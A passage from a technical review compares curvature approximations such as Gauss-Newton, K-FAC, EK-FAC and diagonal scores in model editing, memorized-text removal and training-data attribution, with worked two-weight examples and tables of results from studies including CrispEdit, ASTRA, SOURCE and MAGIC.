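The method measures damage with a Bregman divergence, which is the change in the loss minus the change predicted from the loss's gradient with respect to the model's outputs. The divergence has zero gradient at the original weights even if training never converged, and its Hessian there is exactly the Gauss-Newton matrix G. For cross-entropy loss, with the logits as the outputs, it equals the KL divergence that K-FADE limits.

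CrispEdit approximates G with K-FAC. It rotates a layer's gradient Q into the eigenvectors of the input covariance and of S, sets the high-curvature entries to zero, and rotates back:

Q′ = U_out((U_outᵀ Q U_in) ⊙ M)U_inᵀ

Here U_in and U_out hold the two sets of eigenvectors, and ⊙ multiplies matrices entry by entry. An entry of M is 1 if the product of its two eigenvalues is below a cutoff and 0 otherwise. The method sets the cutoff so that the blocked directions hold a chosen share of the total curvature, such as 70%.

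Ikram and colleagues prove that, for a single layer, G's zero-curvature directions include every change that AlphaEdit's ideal constraint allows. A change that leaves the layer's output the same on all preserved inputs also leaves the model's final output the same on those inputs, so its curvature is zero. But some zero-curvature directions violate the constraint. For example, if later layers use only the sum of two of the layer's outputs, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount changes the layer's output but not the model's final output.

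The proof covers only exact zeros, but both methods use cutoffs in practice. AlphaEdit's default projection blocks only a few dozen directions, so it may allow many changes that CrispEdit blocks.

### A controlled test and a larger one

Ikram and colleagues compared curvature matrices on LeNet-5, an image classifier small enough to compute the exact Hessian. They trained it to 99% accuracy on handwritten digits, then fine-tuned it on pictures of clothing while trying to preserve its accuracy on digits. Each version used the same projected training but a different matrix, and they varied the share of curvature blocked.

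Projecting with the Gauss-Newton matrix balanced the two tasks nearly as well as projecting with the exact Hessian, and K-FAC and EK-FAC came reasonably close. Using the activation covariance alone was clearly worse. This suggests that the output-gradient factor helps when gradient descent produces the edit, and that the interactions K-FAC omits mattered little in this small network.

In the larger test, Llama-3-8B-Instruct received 3,000 ZsRE edits. The models wrote their own answers, which another model graded. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, and GSM8K consists of school maths problems. All figures are percentages.

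| Method | Reliability | Generalization | MMLU | IFEval | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before editing | 2.1 | 1.7 | 69.5 | 69.3 | 73.5 |
| Fine-tuning without projection | 46.8 | 43.1 | 69.3 | 45.0 | 50.0 |
| LocBF-FT | 69.5 | 59.7 | 69.5 | 70.1 | 75.5 |
| Adam-NSCL | 16.6 | 15.5 | 69.2 | 29.6 | 39.5 |
| MEMIT | 0.1 | 0.0 | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1 | 60.6 | 52.7 | 47.7 | 45.5 |
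| CrispEdit | 80.5 | 69.0 | 69.5 | 67.9 | 76.0 |

More edits succeeded with CrispEdit than with AlphaEdit, and CrispEdit did far less damage to the model's other abilities. The apparent gain over the original model on GSM8K is probably noise, because each ability score comes from only 200 questions and has a standard error of about three points.

The two methods differ in much more than their curvature matrices. AlphaEdit computes its update with a formula and needs the subject of each fact as input, while CrispEdit fine-tunes five layers by gradient descent. Ikram and colleagues also chose CrispEdit's cutoff separately for each dataset but ran the other methods with published settings. Adam-NSCL is a closer comparison because it also projects gradients, using the activation covariance. But it did worse than unprotected fine-tuning on reliability, IFEval and GSM8K, so it may have been badly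 tuned for this task.

LocBF-FT, which fine-tunes a single carefully chosen layer and uses no curvature, preserved these abilities as well as CrispEdit did. CrispEdit's edits were more reliable, especially without a question-and-answer prompt, where its reliability was 57.4% against 25.2% for LocBF-FT. Limiting where a model changes can therefore protect broad abilities about as well as a good curvature matrix, though the edits are less reliable.

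An edit's measured success also depends on how researchers test it. Many editing papers use teacher forcing, which gives the model the answer's length and, as it predicts each word, the correct words before it. By that measure, unprotected fine-tuning had a reliability of 99.1%. When the same kind of model wrote freely, it often got stuck repeating itself. For example, when asked about a bird's status, it kept repeating "endangered species".

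CrispEdit preserved other abilities less well on a smaller model. After 3,000 ZsRE edits, Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct's score fell from 48.3% to 32.8% on IFEval and from 61.9% to 57.8% on MMLU.

### The missing per-weight baseline

Neither experiment includes a version that scores each weight separately. Yang and colleagues' own method, FisherEdit, does score weights this way. It keeps the interactions between the inputs of new and earlier edits, but protects other knowledge with a diagonal penalty like the one in elastic weight consolidation. The penalty uses empirical Fisher entries computed from 1,000 MMLU questions.

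On CounterFact, FisherEdit had a higher average of efficacy, generalization and specificity than AlphaEdit on Llama-3-8B (88.8% vs. 87.7%), Qwen2.5-7B (79.2% vs. 76.8%) and Olmo-3-7B (84.1% vs. 82.7%). If AlphaEdit's projection contributes little, this roughly compares a diagonal matrix with the identity matrix, and giving each weight its own importance adds 1.1 to 2.4 points. The comparison leaves out CrispEdit, so it doesn't show what a matrix that includes interactions between weights would add. Using K-FAC's matrix in FisherEdit's penalty, with the rest of the method unchanged, would measure that.

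*Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning* (Wu, Zhang and Raghunathan, 2026) compares diagonal and K-FAC methods, though for teaching a model new material rather than editing single facts. Wu et al. train an earlier version of the model on the new data and add the resulting weight changes to the finished model, optionally removing the most disruptive changes first. The diagonal method scores each change by FⱼⱼΔⱼ², where Δⱼ is the change in weight j, and the other method removes directions found with K-FAC. Both reduced interference when they removed 1% or less, and the paper reports that K-FAC did better with less removed. This agrees with the K-FADE experiment, where a diagonal approximation did much worse than K-FAC. The most direct test for editing would be to run CrispEdit with a mask on single weights that blocks the same share of the estimated curvature.

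### Removing memorized text

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, also use K-FAC's directions, but to delete parts of a model. In three feed-forward layers of OLMo-2-7B, they write each weight matrix as a sum of components, one for each pair of eigenvectors of K-FAC's two factors. They keep enough of the highest-curvature components to account for 60% of the total curvature and set the rest to zero.

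An edit meant to stop a model from reciting memorized text can target directions where the average curvature is low. A memorized passage often has very sharp curvature, but in directions that few other texts use. If a direction has a curvature of 1,000 on one text in a million and zero on all others, its average curvature is only 0.001. Directions that many texts share keep a high average.

The researchers compared this edit with BalancedSubnet, which trains a mask over individual weights to raise the loss on chosen memorized text and keep it low on other text. All values in the table are percentages except perplexity.

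| Measure | Original | BalancedSubnet | K-FAC edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memorized training text recited exactly | 99.9 | 6.0 | 3.4 |
| Historical quotes recited exactly | 99.9 | 60.0 | 16.1 |
| TriviaQA, from memory | 78.0 | 76.6 | 64.8 |
| PopQA, from memory | 80.7 | 77.9 | 59.8 |
| TriviaQA, with a source text | 76.0 | 70.8 | 72.0 |
| GSM8K | 67.5 | 61.0 | 44.7 |
| True-or-false logic expressions | 76.4 | 75.6 | 81.2 |
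| Perplexity | 19.0 | 23.6 | 22.8 |

Both edits suppressed passages like those used to train BalancedSubnet's mask, but the K-FAC edit also suppressed most of the quotes, which neither method had targeted. However, it damaged factual recall and arithmetic much more than BalancedSubnet did. In one maths problem, the K-FAC-edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Factual recall fell most for rare relations, such as a company's chief executive, and barely changed for common ones, such as a country's largest city. Perplexity rose by similar amounts after both edits, so it would not have revealed these differences.

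BalancedSubnet trains its whole mask together, so it accounts for how the masked weights interact. The comparison therefore doesn't show that ignoring interactions made BalancedSubnet narrower. BalancedSubnet also learns from a particular set of passages, which may explain why it left most of the quotes intact. The K-FAC edit used memorized text only to choose the layers and settings.

Curvature may not be essential either. Merullo and colleagues also tried deleting directions found by singular value decomposition, which uses only the weight matrix. On the 7B model, this left 17.5% of the quotes, with slightly lower perplexity than the K-FAC edit. K-FAC had a clearer advantage on an image classifier and on a 1B model, where it left 27.7% of the quotes, compared with 39.6% for singular value decomposition. Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have fully removed any memories, and they expect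 that further training could bring some back.

Merullo and colleagues' results also suggest that CrispEdit might damage rare facts, since it makes its changes in the low-curvature directions that they delete. Changes in those directions do little harm on average, but the directions seem to hold rare facts that broad benchmarks hardly test. GSM8K scores held up after CrispEdit's edits to Llama-3-8B, perhaps because small changes along these directions do less harm than deleting them, but this does not show that rare facts survived as well. Testing the edited models on rare and common relations separately would show whether they did.

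### Directions or single weights?

Editing along directions in weight space is clearly better for limiting damage to other abilities than editing weights individually. In the two-weight example, the best edit changes both weights together, so any method that judges them one at a time will miss it.

It is less clear that curvature directions are places where a model stores particular abilities. Merullo and colleagues' low-curvature components support reciting passages, recalling rare facts and doing arithmetic, which have little in common except that each may depend on directions that few other texts use. The directions also depend on the text used to compute them, so a component with low curvature on general web text could have high curvature on a collection of maths problems.

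Importance scores depend on the choice of coordinates, and scoring directions instead of single weights only partly fixes this. K-FAC's eigenvectors rotate with a transformer's residual stream, so rotating the stream doesn't change the edit's effect on the model. Rescaling a gated unit also leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, but it changes the output-gradient covariance and can therefore change which directions K-FAC selects. Rotation can change the single-weight score ½Hᵢᵢwᵢ², although rescaling doesn't.

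## Training-data attribution: curvature approximations tested against retraining

Pruning, unlearning and editing all produce a changed model, so anyone can measure the damage by running it. Training-data attribution predicts how a model would behave if it had been trained on different data, and checking that prediction requires training a model on that data. Researchers have done this thousands of times with small networks, so they have directly measured how much some curvature approximations reduce the accuracy of the predictions.

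### The influence function

Let L be the average loss over N training examples, and suppose training has found the weights that minimize it. Now give example m slightly more weight by adding ε/N times its own loss, ℓₘ. The minimum moves to new weights w(ε), where the total slope is again zero:

∇L(w(ε)) + (ε/N)∇ℓₘ(w(ε)) = 0

Write t for the gradient of ℓₘ at the original weights. Differentiating the equation with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

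Hw′(0) + t/N = 0, so w′(0) = −H⁻¹t/N

Removing the example means setting ε = −1, which shifts the weights by about H⁻¹t/N. Let q be the gradient of the behaviour someone wants to explain, such as the loss on a test question, known as the query. Removing the example then changes that behaviour by about

qᵀH⁻¹t / N

This is the influence function, and most papers drop the constant 1/N. The shift is nearly the Newton step that Fisher forgetting starts from, applied to a single example.

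The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum, that retraining would lead back to the same minimum, and that removing an example has a small enough effect for a first-order estimate. It also ignores when the model saw the example. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that the formula's predictions agreed closely with retraining for linear and logistic regression, whose single minimum the researchers could compute precisely. Neural networks break all these assumptions to some degree, and their Hessians usually have no inverse, so practical tools replace H with the Gauss-Newton matrix plus damping.

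### How ignoring an interaction reverses a sign

The earlier two-weight matrix has diagonal entries of 1 and off-diagonal entries of 0.9. If the query gradient is (1, 0) and the training gradient is (0.5, 1), the diagonal approximation gives an influence of 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 1 = 0.5. When the behaviour being measured is the loss on the query, a positive score means that removing the training example would raise that loss, so the example helped.

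The full inverse gives

(0.5 − 0.9 × 1)/0.19 ≈ −2.1

so the example actually did harm, and the effect is about four times as large as the diagonal suggests. The query depends only on the first weight. Removing the example pushes that weight up by 0.5, but it also pushes the second weight up by 1, and the first weight has to fall by 0.9 to compensate. The second push wins.

In this example, any off-diagonal entry above 0.5 makes the full matrix's estimate negative. Damping can hide this reversal, because adding more than 0.8 to each diagonal entry makes the estimate positive again. If the two weights belong to different layers, every method that treats layers as independent, including EK-FAC, also gives 0.5.

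### Scoring the predictions

Removing one training example usually changes a network less than changing the random seed, so researchers remove large groups instead. The usual test is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Researchers draw perhaps 100 random subsets of the training data, each half the size of the full set. They train several models on each subset with different seeds and average the models' outputs on a query. They then use the attribution method to predict how each subset's output will differ from that of a network trained on all the data, by adding up the method's scores for the omitted examples. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predictions and the measured outputs, averaged over many queries. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for random scores.

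The linear datamodeling score (LDS) compares only ranks, so a method can score high while badly misjudging the size of every effect. For example, multiplying the curvature matrix by ten leaves the score unchanged. LDS also uses random halves of the data, while someone tracing a behaviour usually wants the few examples that mattered most. Bae and colleagues therefore also removed the highest-scoring examples for a query and counted how often the retrained model got that query wrong.

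### Which approximation costs the most?

Hong and colleagues used the LDS to test a series of approximations, beginning with the exact Hessian. Computing the exact Hessian requires very small networks. Their networks classified 8-by-8-pixel images of handwritten digits and were trained on 1,617 of them. The deepest had eight hidden layers of 16 units, or roughly 3,000 weights. For each setting, they trained about 5,000 models, 50 on each of 100 subsets of the training data. They used a smooth activation function, tanh, so that the Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix would differ.

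In general, influence estimates predicted the results of retraining better when they used a matrix closer to the Hessian. The exact Hessian did best, and the Gauss-Newton matrix matched it or came close, followed by the block-diagonal Gauss-Newton matrix, EK-FAC and K-FAC. This improvement was not certain in advance, because the influence function's other assumptions fail in neural networks.

Hong and colleagues also measured the error of each approximate inverse. They multiplied training gradients by the approximate inverse and then by the exact Hessian, which would return the original gradients if the inverse were perfect. The table shows how much each approximation step from the Hessian to K-FAC contributed to the total error and the total drop in LDS, for the eight-layer network after 1,000 epochs (passes through the data).

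| Step | Share of curvature error | Share of LDS loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 0.04% | 5% |
| Dropping interactions between layers | 8% | 47% |
| Block-diagonal to EK-FAC | 51% | 9% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 41% | 39% |

Ignoring interactions between layers added little to the measured error but accounted for almost half of the drop in LDS, about as much as the two simplifications within layers combined. Most attribution tools stop at EK-FAC, so the last row doesn't apply to them. Up to EK-FAC, ignoring interactions between layers caused 77% of the drop.

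The paper's abstract attributes most of the error and most of the loss in influence quality to the mismatch in eigenvalues between K-FAC and EK-FAC. This mismatch accounts for more than half of the curvature error in five of the eight settings, but never for more than 46% of the LDS loss.

The two columns can differ so much because the error measure gives little weight to directions with low curvature. In the two-weight example, an error of 1 along the direction with curvature 1.9 adds 3.61 to the squared error, while the same error along the direction with curvature 0.1 adds only 0.01. If the query depends equally on the two directions, both errors change the influence score by the same amount. A matrix can therefore look accurate by this measure and still give poor attributions.

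The 47% can't be assumed to hold for other models. The methods' scores had moved close together by 1,000 epochs, so it is a large share of a fairly small gap. The shares also vary a lot between settings. After 10 epochs, replacing the Hessian with Gauss-Newton caused 72% of the loss, and the step to EK-FAC slightly improved the LDS. With one hidden layer and 100 epochs, dropping the interactions between layers accounted for 9% of the loss in a network 16 units wide, but 47%, 25% and 43% at widths of 32, 64 and 128. Such irregular differences suggest a good deal of noise.

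The pattern is clearer for depth. In networks 16 units wide, dropping these interactions accounted for 9% of the LDS loss with one hidden layer, 25% with four and 26% with eight. The discarded blocks also grew relative to the rest of the matrix. Language models are much deeper than these networks, but they are also thousands of units wide and use attention, which these experiments didn't cover.

The paper's table for different widths lists the LDS changes as positive, while its other tables list them as negative. Read literally, the positive values would mean that every approximation improved the LDS, which contradicts the paper's description of the results. The table probably lists shares of the drop instead of changes, but the paper doesn't explain the switch.

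The other concerns how Hong and colleagues handled matrices that have no inverse. Damping would have affected the methods unequally, so they ignored every direction whose curvature was below 10⁻⁴ in absolute value. They never varied this threshold, and it can affect the methods unequally too. With the two-weight matrix, a threshold of 0.2 would discard the direction with curvature 0.1 and change the full matrix's answer from −2.1 to +0.4, which has the wrong sign. The diagonal's answer would stay at 0.5, because both of its entries are 1, well above the threshold. Some of the measured differences between methods could therefore come from the threshold rather than the missing interactions.

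The series also ends at K-FAC and has no version that scores each weight separately. Researchers could test such a version on the same 5,000 models without any more retraining.

### Correcting EK-FAC step by step

Larger networks rule out the exact Hessian, but it is possible to multiply a vector by the Gauss-Newton matrix G without ever building G. An iterative method uses such products to find the vector x for which (G + λI)x = q, where λ is the damping. It starts with a guess and repeatedly corrects it:

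x ← x − α[(G + λI)x − q]

The step size α must be small enough for the highest-curvature direction, so progress in the other directions is slow. In the two-weight example without damping, removing 99% of the error along the low-curvature direction takes about 85 steps. If the curvatures differed by a factor of 1,000, it would take about 4,600 steps.

ASTRA, the method that Wang and colleagues proposed, multiplies each correction by the inverse that EK-FAC provides:

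x ← x − α(P + λI)⁻¹[(G + λI)x − q]

Here P is the EK-FAC matrix. Starting from zero with α = 1, the first step gives exactly the EK-FAC answer. Later steps move the result toward the answer for the full G, which includes the interactions that EK-FAC omits. For this to work, EK-FAC only needs to be accurate enough that all directions converge at similar speeds. ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 steps, but it has to repeat them for every query.

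Wang and colleagues compared ASTRA with EK-FAC on seven tasks, using the same layers and damping for both. ASTRA had a higher LDS on almost all of them.

| Network | Tasks | Result with ASTRA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully connected | Two regression tasks, handwritten digits, and clothing pictures with clean or partly random labels | Improved on most tasks, often more when averaging several models |
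| ResNet-9, a convolutional network | CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.6, up from 0.25, when averaging several models |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | Wikipedia text | Tested on feed-forward layers only, against 1,000 fine-tuned models |

On many of the tasks, ASTRA's LDS was around 0.5 with one model, and averaging the scores from several models often raised it to 0.6. The gain was largest for ResNet-9, but that result overstates the problem for language models. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position in an image, so EK-FAC has to make two extra assumptions about how positions relate to one another. ASTRA also removes the errors from those assumptions.

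This comparison is good evidence that the interactions EK-FAC ignores matter, because the rest of the formula stays the same. It doesn't show how much of the gain comes from interactions between layers, because ASTRA also corrects errors within layers and some noise from drawing only one label per example when fitting EK-FAC. Running ASTRA with a block-diagonal G would separate the gain from interactions between layers from the rest.

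Wang and colleagues also tested which directions matter. On the digit and clothing tasks, they kept only the part of the answer in directions with curvature above a cutoff, which they varied from 0.1 down to 0.00001. Discarding the low-curvature directions lowered the LDS considerably. This makes Hong and colleagues' fixed threshold more of a concern, though the two studies used different networks. It also explains some earlier failures of influence functions. Several public comparisons had found that influence functions computed with the plain iterative method did poorly, sometimes worse than using no curvature at all. Stopping that method after J steps has about the same effect as adding 1/(αJ) to the damping, which mostly suppresses the low-curvature directions.

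### What a cosine of 0.997 measures

EK-FAC looks nearly perfect by one recent measurement, in contrast to these LDS values. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) traces the outputs of two vision-language models, each with about 2 billion parameters, to training examples. In an appendix, the paper reports a cosine fidelity of 0.997 to 0.9996 for EK-FAC, where 1 means that two vectors point in exactly the same direction.

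Yao and colleagues compared EK-FAC with a curvature matrix they built explicitly in small-scale tests, not with retrained models. They don't specify which curvature matrix they used or how large the tests were. If the matrix covered only a single layer, the comparison leaves out interactions between layers. Whichever matrix they used, the comparison can't reveal errors from unconverged training or from the first-order estimate, because these also affect results computed with the exact matrix. They acknowledge that EK-FAC only approximates the effect of retraining, and they list stronger validation against retraining as future work.

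Another result in the same appendix shows why a high cosine can mean little. The researchers also tried an empirical Fisher matrix built from 32 examples, for a part of the model with about 600 million parameters. Multiplying a test gradient by the matrix's damped inverse hardly changed the gradient's direction (cosine 0.987), because the 32 examples covered so few directions that the matrix acted almost like the identity. The usual checks still gave excellent results. The equations were solved accurately, and different sets of 32 examples ranked the training data almost identically (correlation 0.993), but scores can be this stable simply because they contain almost no information about curvature.

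A cosine of 0.997 for EK-FAC would be more informative if reported with the identity matrix's cosine from the same test, because both could be close to 1 if damping dominates.

Small errors in direction can also matter because gradients in large models are often nearly perpendicular. At a cosine of 0.997, the part of the estimate that points the wrong way is 7.7% as long as the correct vector. The 32 gradients had an average cosine of −0.002 with one another. If a query's cosine with the correct vector is also that small, a 7.7% error could reverse the sign of its influence score. That is the worst case, since an error in a random direction would usually be nearly perpendicular to the query as well. Testing whether the scores for actual pairs of examples keep their signs and order would be more informative than measuring the cosine.

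### EK-FAC against no curvature at all

Replacing the curvature matrix with the identity reduces the influence function to the dot product of the two gradients, qᵀt.

The plain iterative method in Wang and colleagues' experiments starts from this score because its initial guess is the query gradient. Its LDS therefore starts at the value for the identity matrix and improves as the method approaches the result for the full matrix. The comparison is clean because the model and query stay the same, but it covers only one query for each of four datasets.

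Bae and colleagues report results for more methods on the clothing pictures. TracIn adds up gradient dot products from several points during training and uses no curvature matrix. Hydra follows the whole training run but sets the Hessian to zero. Their method, SOURCE, also follows the run but uses EK-FAC. The last column averages the scores from ten models.

| Method | Curvature matrix | LDS, one model | LDS, ten models |
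| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TracIn | None | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Hydra | Set to zero | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Influence function | EK-FAC at the end of training | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| SOURCE | EK-FAC at three stages of training | 0.46 | 0.53 |

Averaging ten models helps the two methods with a curvature matrix much more than the two without one, because random differences between training runs obscure part of the benefit of curvature. The comparison between Hydra and SOURCE comes closest to testing curvature alone, since both follow the training run. But it can't isolate the effect of ignoring interactions between weights, because Hydra sets the Hessian to zero, which also removes each weight's own curvature.

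None of these studies tests a true diagonal approximation, so the loss in attribution accuracy from treating each weight separately remains unmeasured. The nearest evidence is McKinney and colleagues' one-step unlearning test, where the diagonal did much worse than K-FAC or EK-FAC, but that test didn't measure how well attribution scores predict the results of retraining.

### Following the training run

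A more accurate curvature matrix doesn't always improve attribution. Bae and colleagues trained models on a regression task and on the clothing pictures, with corrupted labels and for only three epochs. On both tasks, influence functions with EK-FAC did worse than TracIn. The influence formula describes the model that training would eventually reach, but these runs stopped long before that point.

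The two-weight example shows how much the stopping point can matter. Suppose gradient descent with a step size η of 0.1 trains two models from the same starting weights, one with the training example and one without it, and the example's gradient stays at (0.5, 1). A difference d between the two models' weights becomes (I − ηH)d at the next step, plus a new push of ηt. (This again leaves out the factor of 1/N.) After K steps, the effect on the query is

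qᵀ[I − (I − ηH)ᴷ]H⁻¹t

This is +0.13 after 5 steps, turns negative at step 17, reaches −1.2 after 100 steps and approaches −2.1 as training converges. Early on, the two weights have barely affected each other, so the diagonal approximation gets the sign right. The influence function gives −2.1 throughout, which has the wrong sign for the first 16 steps.

Applying the same reasoning to a real run means multiplying a matrix like I − ηH for every training step. SOURCE simplifies this by dividing training into a few segments, three in the main experiments, and assuming that curvature and gradients stay about the same within each. In a segment of K steps, it multiplies the gradient's component along a direction with curvature σ by

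(1 − e^(−ηKσ))/σ

This expression is close to 1/σ for high curvature, as in the influence function, and close to ηK for very low curvature, which is the same for every direction, as in a gradient dot product. Overall, it behaves much like 1/(σ + 1/(ηK)). An influence function with damping is therefore roughly SOURCE with a single segment, and the right damping depends on how long the model trained. Wang and colleagues used this relationship to set the damping in their experiments.

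SOURCE also did better than the other methods at identifying which examples from the first stage still mattered after a model was trained on one dataset and then another. An ordinary influence function can't separate the stages. With six saved versions of the model, SOURCE takes about six times as much compute as an influence function with EK-FAC. It uses EK-FAC's assumption that layers are independent, so the improvement from 0.30 to 0.46 on the clothing pictures comes from modelling the training process better, not from including more interactions between weights.

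### Differentiating through every step

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) treats a training run as one computation from the weight given to each training example to the final model's output. It computes the exact derivative of that output with respect to each example's weight by working backward through every training step. This calculation already includes all interactions between network weights, so it needs no curvature matrix. The only approximation is in predicting the effect of removing examples, which MAGIC does by adding up their derivatives.

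They tested it by removing random sets of 1% of the training data, and compared it with an influence function using EK-FAC and with TRAK, which first compresses the gradients with a random projection. For ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, the LDS was 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for the other methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, it was 0.97, while the other methods did no better than chance.

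These values aren't comparable with ASTRA's 0.6. Ilyas and Engstrom kept the starting weights and data order fixed, so they tested predictions of how one particular model would have changed. In the usual LDS test, the models also differ in their random seeds, and no attribution method can predict the resulting differences from the data. Ilyas and Engstrom also removed 1% of the examples instead of half, which makes a first-order estimate more accurate.

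The comparison still narrows down why the other methods failed in this test. MAGIC is also a first-order estimate and adds up the effects of separate examples as they do, yet it was nearly perfect. Their failure must therefore come from how they estimate each effect, which involves both the approximate curvature and the assumption that training has converged. The test doesn't separate those two causes.

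The method requires training to be smooth, so that a small change in an example's weight has a predictable effect. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth and have to be modified first. The method also needs a lot of compute, with one such derivative taking about as much as the training run itself, according to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026). Each derivative covers every possible subset of the training data, but only for a single query.

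*MathaMAGICal* (2026) applied MAGIC, which computes an exact derivative, to models with 86 and 152 million parameters. Over limited windows of training, MAGIC's LDS ranged from 0.57 to 0.99. Gradient dot products, which replace the curvature matrix with the identity, scored between −0.08 and 0.21 on the same retrained models. The comparison includes no EK-FAC-based method, because the planned one, SOURCE, exceeded a 24-hour limit while processing its first segment.

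Over the full run, the derivative grew by 0.4–0.5% with every step it passed through. At 0.4%, it grows by a factor of about 2 × 10¹⁷ over 10,000 steps. A quarter of the scores overflowed. Limiting the growth fixed the overflow, but the scores then had an LDS of only 0.22 and 0.17 in two runs. With 12 subsets, those values are indistinguishable from chance. The paper suggests that a first-order estimate becomes less accurate the longer training continues after the change. A calculation that includes every interaction between weights can therefore still fail to predict retraining.

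## What influence scores can show about language models

If a training document gets a high influence score for a harmful answer, it is tempting to say that the document caused the answer. Someone who says this could mean any of three things:

- Resemblance: the document and the answer have something in common, such as a topic, a name or a sentence structure.
- Reweighting: counting the document slightly more or less in training would change how likely the answer is.
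- Intervention: removing or rewriting the document and training again would change the behaviour.

The influence formula estimates the effect of reweighting a training document. Anyone can check for resemblance by reading the document, but checking the other two claims requires retraining the model.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to compute influence scores for large language models. Retraining a 52-billion-parameter model to check the scores would have taken far too much compute, so a lot of the evidence came from reading the highest-ranked texts. Reading them can show that they resemble the model's output, but not that training on them influenced it.

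### Models trained with and without the evidence

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test on pairs of small GPT-2-style models trained from scratch. They trained one model in each pair on all the text, and the other on the same text without either the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or those that supported certain facts. If only the first model learned the pattern or facts, it probably learned them from the removed sentences. The researchers then checked whether influence scores ranked those sentences highly.

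The training sets ranged from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. At the largest size, leaving out sentences with reflexives such as "himself" cut accuracy on reflexives from 75.0% to 49.9%, which is chance. Leaving out the evidence for facts lowered accuracy much less. Of 601 facts with enough support in the text, the model trained on everything got 18.8% right, and the model trained without the evidence got 15.1% right. The researchers scored only the 52 facts that the first model got right and the second got wrong.

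The study compared three influence methods. GradSim takes the cosine similarity of two gradients and ignores curvature. TrackStar corrects the gradients with an empirical Fisher matrix for each block of weights, and K-FAC corrects them with its usual two Kronecker factors. Each training sentence's score was its influence on the correct test sentence minus its influence on an incorrect version. For the largest model, the table shows how many of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the pattern, on average.

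| Pattern | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reflexives ("The boy hurt himself") | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |
| Words that need a negative ("I'm not playing anymore") | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Quantifiers after "there" ("There are few cars") | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Questions such as "Which girls ran?" | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |

For facts, the best result was 35%, or 26% for a model trained on Wikipedia.

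The researchers also tried BM25, a search-engine formula that scores texts by the words they share. It scored perfectly on reflexives, matched the best influence method on the "which" questions and did worse on everything else. The perfect score means little because the researchers defined the reflexive sentences by their word forms. Subtracting the score for "The boy hurt herself" leaves little for BM25 to match except "himself", and every sentence with that word counts as correct.

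The low scores for facts may understate how well the methods work. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top-ranked sentences mentioned only one of the fact's two names, so they counted as misses. But the reduced model's training data also excluded such sentences when the name was uncommon, so some of them may have helped teach the fact. Another problem is that all three methods scale every gradient to the same length, which favours fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

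The paired models show what happens without the missing sentences, so the results are evidence of more than resemblance for that set as a whole. They don't show that the ten highest-ranked sentences mattered more than others with the same pattern. Ranking by the correct sentence alone worked much less well for reflexives and words like "anymore". That limits ordinary use, where nobody supplies an incorrect version that differs only in the relevant word.

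### Richer curvature helped, but not consistently

K-FAC beat GradSim on all four patterns, by 9 to 18 percentage points. TrackStar, which also uses curvature, did slightly better than K-FAC on facts but far worse than GradSim on the "which" questions.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of interactions between weights, because TrackStar and K-FAC differ in other ways too. The researchers used a random projection to compress each weight matrix's gradient to 64 by 64 numbers, about a thousandth of the size of the larger matrices in their bigger model. TrackStar estimates curvature from these compressed gradients, using labels from the data. K-FAC estimates its factors at full size, using labels drawn from the model, then folds them into the projection. TrackStar also downweights directions common to the test sentences. Any of these differences could explain why one method beats the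 other on a given task.

In a smaller test, EK-FAC found 56.1% of the grammatical patterns on average, barely more than K-FAC's 55.9%. Hong and colleagues had found a larger benefit from EK-FAC when predicting the results of retraining, which is a different task from finding sentences with a known pattern. No version scored single weights or included interactions between layers.

### Rewriting works better than reweighting

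In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how changing fine-tuning data based on influence scores affects abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to rank fine-tuning examples by their influence on 300 abstentions and selected the top and bottom 2.5%. They then retrained four open models with the selected examples deleted, counted twice or given rewritten answers.

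Deleting or double-counting the examples had weak effects, often no better than those of making the same change to random examples and sometimes in the wrong direction. Weighting the examples differently didn't help. This is a poor result for the formula, because these changes are the closest to what it describes. However, the formula describes a tiny change to one example, and the experiment made a large change to many at once.

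Rewriting the answers as abstentions had a much larger effect. The table shows how often each model declined to answer unanswerable questions.

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Examples predicted to help abstention rewritten | Examples predicted to hurt it rewritten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
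| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

The models also declined somewhat more questions that they should have answered.

These results show that the scores can find useful examples to rewrite, but not that the original examples caused the behaviour. If t is an example's original gradient and t′ its gradient after rewriting, replacing it changes the behaviour by about

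qᵀH⁻¹(t − t′)/N

The influence score covers only the part with t. The part with t′ comes from the new answer, which did not exist when the researchers computed the score. Luo and colleagues make the same distinction. They also found that examples at both ends of the ranking tended to involve unanswerable questions, which explains why teaching the model to abstain on them would work.

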